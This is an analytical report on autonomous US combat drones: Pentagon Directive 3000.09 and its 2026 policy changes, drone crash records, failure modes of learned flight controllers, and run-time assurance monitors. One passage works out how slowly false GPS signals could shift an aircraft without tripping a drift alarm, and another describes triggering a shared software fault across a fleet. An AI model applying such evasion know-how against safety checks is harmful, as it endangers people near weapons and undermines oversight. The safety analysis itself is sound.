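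A commander can exercise the required judgment by setting limits before the flight, so a person need not approve every shot. The directive defines weapons that attack without further human input and sets out how to get them approved. It does not require a human operator in the loop, although a defence official claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive one "has always been in the loop". The official may have been describing current practice, which would fit Just Security's reading that the US military does not now authorise offensive weapons of this kind. Just Security adds that the Pentagon has not said directly that it has none in use.

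### The senior review and its exemptions

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding, when the military makes them available for real operations. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

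Before development, the reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they look for evidence from realistic tests, including tests against enemy countermeasures. They also verify that operators understand the weapon's limits, engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended, and lawyers have reviewed it.

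Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The two defensive exemptions also apply only when the weapon's target is equipment. A CCA that shot down missiles heading for an F-22 might qualify under the first exemption, as long as an operator could still intervene.

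As the Air Force describes them, CCA on attack missions fall under the semi-autonomous exemption and need no senior review. The Air Force expects to update CCA mission software often. An update that improved how a CCA tracks an approved target would need testing but no senior review, while one that added a mode for choosing targets would need the review. The review therefore depends on someone recognising that an update adds such a mode, and software that finds a lost target again is a borderline case.

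The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The requirement for appropriate human judgment still applies after a waiver, but senior officials no longer check that it is met. Outsiders can't tell how often reviews or waivers happen. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process.

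### The 2026 missile tests

Both American CCA types have fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The YFQ-44A was first, in a test the U.S. Air Force announced on 15 July 2026. It fired at a "digital target", which existed only as data, in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert. Earlier flights had carried inert missiles to test the aircraft's handling, and the Air Force had then checked in simulation that the aircraft carried out an operator's weapon commands precisely.

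Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice-president, told The War Zone that the aircraft took off from Edwards, Anduril's Lattice software received a track of the simulated target, and an operator then ordered the aircraft to engage. Air Data News reported that the aircraft carried out the weapon sequence after a human operator had authorised it, in keeping with the Air Force's policy on weapon release.

Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reported on 1 December that the YFQ-42A had fired the same type of missile at a digital target over the same desert, this time from an internal weapons bay. Under the policy for the whole CCA programme, a human operator decides on release, so an operator presumably authorised this shot too.

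These were semi-autonomous attacks as the directive defines them, and they show that software can relay an operator's order to a real missile. They are weak evidence of how the system would handle a moving target or a broken link. Because the target existed only as data, the missile could not confuse one real aircraft with another.

The AIM-120 briefly poses the same problem even when a crewed fighter launches it, because near the end of its flight it searches with its own radar and homes in without help. The directive classes such missiles as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make the seeker likely to find only the selected targets when it switches on. In most shots, though, the missile flies for only a minute or two, while a CCA could fly for hours under an old approval.

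### What changed in 2026

In April, without telling the public, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which US forces decide what to attack. Bloomberg News obtained the document and described it in a June report that NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes an expected shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", usually called a move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop. The chapter also says that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

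The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them, and it leaves commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. Asked about the document, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". The official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future, so both statements can be true. Doctrine does not approve particular weapons, so an autonomous CCA would still need the senior review.

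The second change came from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which was signed on 5 June and ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The update must respect the chain of command and follow the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster while requiring systems to be reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That is close to real-time human oversight, but the memorandum never mentions human judgment over the use of force, so it gives little indication of whether the updated directive would keep its central phrase.

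Another provision affects the companies that write CCA software. No company may be able to disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The AI company Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

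The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. As of early December, there appears to be no public report that the Pentagon issued the update. It may be late, or the Pentagon may have issued it without an announcement, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 edition remains the latest known text.

### Should the rules be faster?

The administration mainly argues that the old procedures are too slow for competition with countries that take less care. NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that delayed AI, and accuses competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. Some evidence supports the second claim. Just Security reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia deployed the V2U drone in February 2025. The drone can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator.

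Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued for speed when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The article gives an estimate that drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. This strongly supports buying cheap drones, but many of those drones have human pilots, so it is weaker support for letting software choose targets. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

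Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that new technology can make a policy outdated within six months. That is a reasonable argument for the annual reviews but a weaker one for loosening the approval process, because frequent software changes also create more chances for error.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, made the opposing case in a letter to Hegseth. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, after which an allied country might close its bases or airspace to US forces (Gallego, 2026). An adversary would then have a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon the Pentagon had fielded in haste. Gallego asked whether allies had been briefed about autonomous weapons crossing their territory, and wanted answers by 26 June. He had received no reply when NOTUS interviewed him the week after he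 sent the letter.

Gallego's concern about manipulation applies to a CCA that has lost its link. An enemy who can jam the link and feed the radar a false target can cut off the supervisor and mislead the software at the same time. The directive now requires tests against realistic countermeasures, and a shorter test programme would probably cover fewer of them.

Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he said Congress should put the human role in decisions about force into law. A Senate defence bill would partly do this by forbidding the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require reports to Congress on incidents with autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, July 2026) reports that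 a Senate committee has approved the bill. The bill takes the quoted phrase from the directive but does not define it, so the standard would be harder to repeal but just as difficult to apply.

Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon has trouble following its existing guidance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage and not all of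 them weapons. But the directive relies on the same principles and requires monitoring of autonomous weapons that go through review.

Human decisions can also be wrong. NOTUS reports that US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran early in the 2026 war, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military site. Some targeting experts hope software could catch such errors, for example by checking a target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to examine. This would be a good use of faster AI adoption, and nothing in Directive 3000.09 prevents it.

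The claim that the directive causes delay is not convincing so far for CCA. Both types went into production four months early under the 2023 rules, and they are exempt from the senior review because they are semi-autonomous. The review might slow a future version that selects its own targets, but the Pentagon has not published how long reviews take, so it is hard to justify weakening the reviews to save time.

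### Human judgment and meaningful human control

Many campaigners for a treaty want a stricter standard, called meaningful human control. The term has no agreed definition, but it usually means that a person should understand what a weapon will do in the circumstances of a particular attack and be able to limit or stop it. "Control" suggests that someone still has influence after a commander has made a careful decision, whereas "human judgment" can be complete at that point.

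The difference matters for the CCA with a broken link. The pilot exercised judgment by approving the target, so the directive allows an attack within the limits of that approval. Under a strict version of meaningful human control, the CCA should hold its fire because nobody can cancel the attack if circumstances change. A looser version would allow the attack if the limits on target, time and area were tight enough for the pilot to foresee the result.

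The strict version would also rule out many ordinary missiles, which can't be recalled after launch either, and few governments would give them up. A better test is how much can change between the last human decision and the impact. Little can change if a human approved the strike thirty seconds earlier and the target is tracked continuously, unlike with the three-hour-old order to attack vehicles described earlier. The directive already applies this idea by limiting time and area, but it would be stronger if it required commanders to justify those limits.

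Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which he has called "morally repugnant", and the UN set 2026 as its target for a binding treaty. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The group of government experts they set up in 2016 was still working on draft text in 2025.

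According to Just Security, the talks had made modest progress by mid-2026 but had not achieved their main goals, partly because countries disagreed over how to define the weapons. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Its report was due to go to a review conference in November 2026. Just Security's assessment predates that meeting, so it does not cover the outcome.

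## How remotely piloted and AI-piloted aircraft fail

Remotely piloted aircraft crash when a part breaks, the crew makes a mistake or the radio link fails, and many accidents combine two of these. All three can also bring down an AI-piloted aircraft, and its software can choose a bad manoeuvre or fly a good one wrongly while no human is flying the aircraft. Remotely piloted aircraft have a record of millions of flight hours. The record for collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is tiny, and most of the evidence about how they fail comes from a single crash.

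### The accident record of the MQ-9

The US military's worst category of accident is the Class A mishap, which kills or permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft or costs at least $2.5 million. Aircraft shot down by enemies do not count. The MQ-9 averaged 7.2 Class A mishaps a year from fiscal 2015 to 2021, and nearly 4.6 aircraft a year were total losses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (2025). When that article was published, the Air Force had not updated its public MQ-9 figures since fiscal 2021.

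Comparing the MQ-9 with other aircraft requires a mishap rate per 100,000 flight hours. By the early 2010s its lifetime rate was 4.58, and that of its smaller predecessor, the MQ-1 Predator, was 7.58. If the MQ-9 fleet flew roughly 300,000 hours a year between 2015 and 2021 (an assumption, not an official figure), 7.2 mishaps a year would be a rate of about 2.4. Rates usually fall like this as crews and engineers get to know an aircraft. The MQ-9's rate followed much the same trend as those of most crewed Air Force types, while the F-16's was considerably higher. Taking the pilot out of the cockpit does not seem to have made the MQ-9 unusually prone to accidents.

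Newer counts cover all of the Air Force's uncrewed aircraft, which had 87 Class A mishaps in a decade, according to *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025). The yearly number fell from nine in 2023 to three in 2025 up to 5 August. The counts don't include flight hours, so the drop may only mean that the drones flew less. Mishaps may also have fallen among crewed aircraft, since the Air Force as a whole had its fewest Class A mishaps in ten years in 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*.

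The shares of accidents due to people, machinery and links are much less certain, and the available figures are old. Among early American military drones, human factors played a part in 21 to 68 percent of accidents, depending on the type of aircraft, and for most types electrical or mechanical failure was a more common cause. In another set of 68 drone accidents, people accounted for 65 percent of the 287 contributing factors. These results can both be right because several human mistakes may lie behind a single mechanical failure. Analysts also classify the same accident differently. The first count had categories for human factors, maintenance, the aircraft and unknown causes, but none for lost links.

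Design errors deserve more attention than these categories give them. *A human factors accident analysis framework for UAV loss of control* examined 60 reports of drones that went out of control in flight, the most common kind of drone accident. Design and manufacturing errors were the leading cause, at 34 percent. In 55 percent of cases, the operator made no attempt to recover the aircraft. An AI-piloted aircraft depends even more on its designers, because its supervisor has fewer ways to recover it.

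### Broken parts, crew mistakes and lost links

Some MQ-9 losses would have happened with any kind of pilot. On 31 August 2025, one crashed in the Middle East because chafed wiring inside its fuel control unit starved the engine of fuel, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2026). Another lost its propeller over the Mediterranean. Investigators suspected a worn retaining ring but could not be sure because the wreckage was unrecoverable. Better mission software might have chosen a safer place for either aircraft to come down, but it would not have restored thrust.

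Other accidents happen when control passes between the crew and the automation. In February 2024 an MQ-9 in Africa struck the ground just past the end of the runway. Its pilot did not set the throttle correctly when switching out of automatic take-off, and then did not add power as the aircraft sank, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa*. An aircraft that flies its own departure avoids this mistake because it has no handover at that point.

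In August 2023 an MQ-9 lost the signal from its ground station just as it touched down, so it automatically took off again for another landing attempt. The crew did not follow the go-around procedure or check the throttle and pitch settings on their console. When the signal returned, the aircraft presumably applied those settings. It stalled four seconds later, and the pilot made the stall worse by pulling up steeply. U.S. Air Force investigators named both the lost signal and the crew's omissions as causes.

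A 2017 loss is closer to the problem of a CCA acting on an old order. After interference cut the signal from an MQ-9, its crew followed the emergency procedure and shut off the signal to the aircraft so that it would fly a stored route home. The crew due to land it had tried to load a new route, but the upload failed, so the aircraft still had the previous crew's route, which led away from the airfield and was too long for the fuel on board. The autopilot followed that route correctly. The aircraft crashed two hours and thirteen minutes after the link failed, according to a U.S. Department of Defense investigation summary.

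### The loss of Russia's S-70

A Russian S-70 Okhotnik, a large stealth drone built to fly beside crewed fighters, may also have been lost after its link failed. It came down near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine on 5 October 2024. It had taken off with a crewed Su-57 fighter from Akhtubinsk, about 600 kilometres from the front, to test its abilities in combat conditions, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s S-70 Okhotnik crash casts doubt on Russian claims*. Russia had reportedly built only two prototypes.

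Accounts from that day conflict over who shot down the S-70. ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east* reported a Ukrainian claim to have shot down a Russian warplane. *Russian S-70 “Okhotnik” Heavy Stealth Drone Shot Down Over Ukraine* (2024) gave two versions, in which either a Ukrainian Su-27 fired the missile or the Su-57 did after a data-link fault. Videos favour the second. The clips described in The Aviationist's *Insane Videos Show The Moment A Russian S-70 UCAV Is Shot Down* (2024) show two aircraft flying one behind the other and a streak of smoke going from the rear one to the front one. RAND's *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024) also concludes that Russia shot down its own drone after the drone flew uncontrolled into Ukrainian territory.

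The reason the S-70 was uncontrolled is still a matter of speculation. Kyiv Post, citing intercepted Russian radio traffic, reported that the drone malfunctioned, the Su-57 pilot could not regain radio control, and he was ordered to destroy it before it entered Ukrainian-controlled airspace. Jamming, a broken radio or a fault in the flight software would all fit that account. A broken radio alone would not explain why the drone kept flying towards Ukrainian-controlled airspace, unless it had no working stored route to follow when it lost its link. The loss is also poor evidence about AI pilots, because it is unclear how many of the S-70's decisions were automated.

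The case is more useful as evidence about backups. The ground operator and the Su-57 pilot both needed the drone's radio to control it, so they were not the separate backups they appeared to be. If the radio failed, Russia lost both at once and could stop the drone only with a missile, which did not depend on the drone's equipment.

### The YFQ-42A crash

A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from a General Atomics-owned airport in the California desert at about 1 p.m. on 6 April 2026. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft, one of several the company had built to represent the production version, was a total loss. General Atomics announced a pause in flights the same day and said it was too early to speculate about the cause (*Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident*, 2026).

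Just over six weeks later, General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributed the mishap to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company had since changed the software, and technical authorities had endorsed the change after a joint review with the Air Force. Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* reports that, according to a spokesman, flights had resumed on 20 May, the day before the announcement.

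David Alexander, who runs General Atomics' aircraft business, gave the fullest explanation to Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. The company's standard autopilot had flown nearly 700,000 sorties and 9.3 million hours, but on aircraft that fly for a long time and manoeuvre gently. A CCA has to make violent turns without overstressing its airframe, so the YFQ-42A had a new "fighter autopilot", which had made only about 43 flights. The standard autopilot's record was weak evidence that the new one was safe. Even 43 flights without a crash would have shown only, with 95 percent confidence, that the crash rate was below about 7 percent per flight.

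The reported fault was in the flight autonomy, or autopilot. This is separate from the mission software that Collins and Shield AI are developing, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) calls the "AI pilot". Some accounts confused the two. OECD's *AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents with a machine-written summary, refers to an investigation into "the AI system's malfunction". Someone who relied on that summary might ask for better tests of the mission software's tactics, which would not have found an error in the aircraft's weight. The crash doesn't show that the AI pilot is reliable either, because it happened just after take-off, before any tactics were needed.

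Neither General Atomics nor the Air Force has published the size or direction of the error. They have not said whether the wrong figure came from a person, a fuel sensor or the calculation, or why simulation and ground tests did not reveal it. They also have not described the aircraft's movements before impact or said whether an operator saw a warning in time to act on it. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell whether the software change fixed one wrong figure or a weakness in how the autopilot checks its figures.

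Colonel Helfrich of the Air Force said the response had vindicated the policy of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. That policy is sensible for an uncrewed aircraft flying over empty desert. But it depends on tests finding most of the faults before the aircraft reach ordinary units, and the Air Force ordered production only four weeks after the YFQ-42A flew again.

### Why a wrong centre of gravity is dangerous

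The centre of gravity is the point where an aircraft would balance, and the aircraft rotates around it in flight. This point moves as the aircraft burns fuel and releases weapons. An autopilot has to know roughly where the centre of gravity is.

Trimble describes the new autopilot as using "non-linear inversion". This kind of autopilot works backwards from the desired motion, using the equations of flight to calculate the control movements that will produce it. If it uses the wrong weight or centre of gravity, those movements will be wrong for the actual aircraft, even if the equations are correct.

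A simple estimate shows the size of the effect:

**unwanted pitch acceleration = lift × error in centre of gravity ÷ pitch inertia**

Suppose a 4,000-kilogram jet is in level flight, so its lift is about 39,000 newtons, and its pitch inertia (its resistance to tipping its nose up or down) is 15,000 kg·m². These are round, illustrative numbers unrelated to the crash data. If the autopilot's estimate of the centre of gravity is off by 10 centimetres, the nose accelerates by about 15 degrees per second every second. Without a correction, it would swing more than 7 degrees in the first second.

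Sensors normally detect such a swing, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces to stop it. This is harder shortly after take-off, because the aircraft has little height to lose and is flying slowly, so its control surfaces produce less force. At half the speed, they produce a quarter of the force. If the true centre of gravity is too far back, the aircraft may also be unstable, so that a small upward movement of the nose creates a force that pushes it up further. A correction designed for a stable aircraft may then be too small or come too late.

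If the software has the wrong weight for an aircraft, its protections can fail to prevent a stall. An aircraft stalls, losing much of its lift, below a speed that rises with the square root of its weight. If the autopilot treats the 4,000-kilogram jet as weighing 3,200 kilograms and calculates a stalling speed of 60 metres per second, the true figure is about 67. A protection that keeps the jet above 63 metres per second would then work as designed and still let it stall. Alexander said that the autopilot places limits on the commands to protect the aircraft and that scaling them with speed "gets really complicated".

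### How a learned controller can fail

An engineer can correct the aircraft's weight in a conventional autopilot by changing one number, but a learned controller may not store the weight as a single number. If the controller trained on an aircraft with one fixed weight, that weight influenced thousands of internal settings, and developers have to retrain and retest it to fix the error. They can make the problem less likely by varying the weight, wind and other conditions during training.

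The main flight evidence comes from VISTA, a modified F-16 that learned controllers flew against another aircraft in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) describes it as the only AI-flown aircraft to have demonstrated live, high-performance air combat. These flights showed that a learned controller can manoeuvre a fighter, but under easier conditions than a CCA would face. No published military jet accident appears to involve a learned controller, so the table gives the nearest evidence for each kind of failure.

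| Failure | Where it has appeared |
|---|---|
| Conditions absent from training | Simulation |
| Gap between simulation and flight | Flights of small drones |
| Misread sensors | Flight, with conventional software |
| Deceived navigation | Flight, in airliners and drones |
| Orders misinterpreted between software layers | No published CCA case; the 2023 MQ-9 crash involved a similar confusion between crew and autopilot |

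**Conditions absent from training.** A learned controller produces a command for any input, including one unlike anything in its training. If it has trained only against fighters that turn to attack, it may respond to an airliner on a steady course as if the airliner were about to turn. Researchers can measure this weakness in simulation. CoinRun, for example, is a video game that generates new levels to test whether a learned agent has acquired a general skill. Agents commonly do worse on levels they have not practised. Air combat has no fixed set of situations to practise, and an enemy will look for ones the developers left out.

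Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, rewarding good results, and requires far more crashes than anyone could afford with real jets. The controller therefore learns in a simulator and may come to rely on details that are true only there. Search describes a simulator in which a virtual F-16 has to fly through a narrow tunnel about 1.5 nautical miles long. It represents the aircraft with 13 equations, and models of this type often assume a flat Earth and an airframe that never bends. These simplifications are reasonable for research because they let people try out a new sensor or training method in days. However, they also make success in the tunnel weak evidence of how the controller would handle a real jet with a delayed sensor and a flexing wing.

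The VISTA teams narrowed the gap by testing each controller in a software simulation and then on the aircraft's hardware before a live flight, which could take months or years. Search reasonably treats this slow process as an obstacle to delivering CCA, but some of the time is spent gathering evidence that a faster simulator cannot supply.

**Misread sensors.** VISTA's software received the other aircraft's data directly, in a set of fewer than 100 values, so it did not have to find its opponent. Real sensors could send it megabits every second. Search lists problems a CCA would have to cope with, including radar-warning receivers that give false alarms and infrared cameras that lose a target against the sky.

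Radar can also report an aircraft at the wrong distance. It measures distance by timing the echo of a pulse, and if the next pulse leaves before the echo returns, the radar can match the echo to the wrong pulse. At 10,000 pulses per second, the radar can measure only up to 15 kilometres without ambiguity, so an aircraft 40 kilometres away may appear to be 10 kilometres away. Radars vary their pulse rate to resolve this, but a controller that trained on perfect positions would not have learned to allow for errors in the first reading.

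Conventional software has already misread sensors in flight. IBTimes UK's *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch* describes the crash of a Watchkeeper, a British Army drone. A wet runway gave its laser altimeter a false height, and its software had trouble recognising turbulence. The investigation did not blame the crew, but found that they lacked awareness of the weather and that the manufacturer had given too little information about the manual override.

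An aircraft that loses GPS can fall back on inertial navigation, which estimates position by adding up the aircraft's movements. The reported drift is typically 0.8 nautical miles (about 1.5 kilometres) an hour or worse, so after a two-hour patrol without GPS, the aircraft could be 3 kilometres from its calculated position.

False GPS signals can be more dangerous than no signal, because the aircraft may not switch to its backup. Airline pilots flying near conflict zones have reported false signals since 2023. Software can compare GPS with the inertial estimate and reject a sudden jump, but it has to tolerate some disagreement because the inertial estimate drifts. If it allows for a drift of 1.5 kilometres an hour, an attacker could shift the GPS position by 0.4 metres per second without raising an alarm, and after an hour the aircraft could be almost 1.5 kilometres off course. This would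 fool a conventional autopilot as well as a learned one, but on a CCA, mission software may also use the position to decide which area the aircraft may search or which contact matches an earlier report.

**One software layer can misinterpret another's commands.** A learned controller relies on conventional software to fly the aircraft. In the VISTA programme, the controller could move the stick, rudder and throttle, and the F-16's flight control system turned those inputs into movements of the control surfaces. On a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), mission autonomy software similarly passes manoeuvres to flight autonomy software. Each layer can work correctly on its own but be designed with different assumptions about the other.

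Suppose mission autonomy plans a 90-degree turn at 250 metres per second to stay out of closed airspace 1,500 metres ahead. The plan uses a 6 g turn, which has a radius of about 1,080 metres and would leave 420 metres to spare. But the aircraft is carrying heavy missiles, so flight autonomy limits the turn to 4 g. The radius grows to about 1,650 metres, and the aircraft goes 150 metres into the closed airspace. The limit was correct, but mission autonomy needed to receive it before planning the turn.

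The Air Force's common standard for CCA software should reduce such mistakes by specifying how the layers exchange data. It cannot eliminate them unless it also specifies what each value means and how quickly one layer must report a new limit to the other. The risk is greatest when one company's software moves to another company's aircraft.

### One fault in every aircraft

A software fault can exist in every aircraft that runs the same version, whereas a human pilot's mistake usually affects only one. The usual accident rate does not show this difference.

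Imagine a fleet of 100 aircraft, each with a 0.1 percent chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing two or more in a day is

**1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ − (100 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹⁹) ≈ 0.5%**

The first subtraction removes the chance of no losses, and the second removes the chance of exactly one. The chance of losing all 100 is too small to plan for.

If all the aircraft instead share one fault that has a 0.1 percent chance of occurring each day, nothing happens on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 100 fail on the remaining day. The average in both cases is one aircraft every ten days, so the failure rate per 100,000 flight hours would eventually look the same. For most of that time, the fleet with the shared fault would appear to have a perfect record.

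Real fleets fall between these extremes. If only a tenth of the risk is shared, the daily chance of losing every aircraft is one in 10,000, or about one such loss every 27 years. The shared fault also needs a trigger that reaches every aircraft, such as a particular date or a jamming signal over the whole area. This happened to crewed jets in February 2007, when a software fault made a group of F-22s lose navigation and other systems as they crossed the International Date Line. Their pilots followed the tanker aircraft back to Hawaii, and none of the jets was lost.

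An enemy can trigger these failures deliberately. If it finds a false radar signal that deceives one CCA, it can try the signal on every other CCA with the same software, so the failures will be far from independent. Frequent updates add to this danger because a mistake in an overnight update could reach the whole fleet by morning.

Shared software makes a second accident from the same cause less likely, because engineers can correct the fault in every aircraft after one crash, whereas thousands of pilots would each have to learn the lesson. But the correction comes too late if many aircraft encounter the conditions that trigger the fault at the same time, before it has been discovered.

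Having two types of CCA limited the effect of the April crash. While the YFQ-42A was grounded, Airmen continued to fly the YFQ-44A, which has a different autopilot. But a fault in shared mission software could ground both types. The Air Force's plan to pick one main supplier of that software would simplify training and updates. Keeping a second company's software tested and ready on both types would cost more, but it would let the Air Force keep flying if it had to stop using the main supplier's software.

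## Limits on an AI pilot and the evidence that they hold

Developers cannot foresee every situation in which a learned controller might make a mistake, so they also limit the harm a mistake can do. Run-time assurance is a separate, simpler system that monitors a controller in flight and overrides it before the aircraft breaks a safety limit. If it works, the aircraft stays above its minimum height and inside its permitted airspace even when the AI pilot makes a serious mistake.

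The main attraction of run-time assurance is that the monitor and its backup are small enough for engineers to analyse in detail. Most learned controllers are neural networks, which use thousands of numbers set during training to turn sensor readings into commands. Nobody can yet prove in general how a large one will behave. Until that changes, run-time assurance is the most likely way to get such controllers certified, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023).

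### How a monitor overrides a controller

Suppose a CCA must stay above 5,000 feet. Many times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The learned controller reads the sensor data and sends a command, such as lowering the nose.
2. The monitor predicts where that command would take the aircraft, and whether a backup manoeuvre could still keep it above 5,000 feet afterwards.
3. If the backup would still work, the command goes through unchanged.
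4. If it would not, the monitor adjusts the command or replaces it with the backup manoeuvre, such as a pull-up.
5. When the controller's commands are safe again, the monitor lets them through.

The prediction matters because an aircraft can still be within every limit when it can no longer be saved. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, give the example of a wingman that is still at the minimum distance from its leader but is closing too fast to avoid a collision. A monitor that waited for the wingman to break the limit would act too late.

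F-16s already carry a system of this kind, which supervises human pilots. It compares the jet's predicted path with the terrain, and if the two meet, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It acts only after the point when a human pilot would have acted, so it seldom interferes with pilots who are flying low on purpose. The system uses no machine learning. The same principle can apply to an AI pilot because the monitor checks only the command and the state of the aircraft, not how the controller produced the command.

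Monitors differ in how much they override the controller. A switching monitor replaces the controller's commands with a planned manoeuvre until the danger has passed. It is fairly easy to check, because engineers can study that one manoeuvre thoroughly, but every intervention interrupts the task. A filtering monitor changes the controller's command only as much as safety requires. This lets the aircraft operate close to its limits, but the monitor has to calculate a new safe command in every cycle.

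### The control barrier condition

A filtering monitor needs a rule for how fast the aircraft may approach a limit. Many researchers use a control barrier function, written h(x), where x is the state of the aircraft, including its position, speed and attitude. The function is zero or more when the aircraft is safe and negative when it has broken the limit. For an altitude floor, h is simply the height above the floor. The rule is

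**rate of change of h(x) ≥ −α(h(x))**

Engineers choose the function α, which is zero at the limit and grows with distance from it. The aircraft may therefore approach quickly from far away but may not approach at all once it is at the limit. With α(h) = 0.1h per second, the rule gives these rates of descent:

| Height above the floor (feet) | Fastest permitted descent (feet per second) |
|---|---|
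| 1,000 | 100 |
| 500 | 50 |
| 200 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 |

If the controller commands a descent of 50 feet per second at 200 feet, the filter allows only 20. An aircraft that always descended as fast as the rule allowed would take about 16 seconds to get from 1,000 feet to 200. It would keep slowing after that and, in the mathematical model, never reach the floor. The rule does not limit climbing.

A steeper rule would let the aircraft use more of its airspace. With α(h) = 0.5h, it could descend at 500 feet per second when it was 1,000 feet above the floor. But slowing as quickly as that rule requires would take an upward acceleration of 250 feet per second every second, or nearly 8 g, on top of the 1 g that keeps an aircraft level. The gentler rule requires only about 0.3 g extra. A CCA limited to 4 g could therefore follow only the gentler rule, and the guarantee holds only if the aircraft can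 carry out the commands.

Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) left those control limits out of their proof in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*. They tuned their filter to keep its commands reasonable, and in simulation it kept an aircraft away from other aircraft and inside a geofence, a boundary defined by coordinates. The result supports the method, but the proof does not cover an aircraft that has reached its g limit.

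A controller also cannot set the rate of descent directly. It changes the lift, which changes the pitch, which changes the descent. One solution is to apply the rule twice, first to the height and then to the gap between the actual rate of descent and the fastest permitted rate. The filter then starts to raise the nose before the aircraft reaches that limit.

### The X-62A and the Guardrails tests

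The X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that DARPA used in its Air Combat Evolution programme, is the main aircraft for testing AI pilots at full scale. It began close-combat flights against a crewed F-16 in 2023, according to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*. In May 2024 the jet carried Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall while AI flew it at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed aircraft (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

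In April 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used a real infrared sensor to find a target. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights, after three months of integration and ground tests. The company supplied both the agents and the sensor, and its announcement does not give the number of failed attempts.

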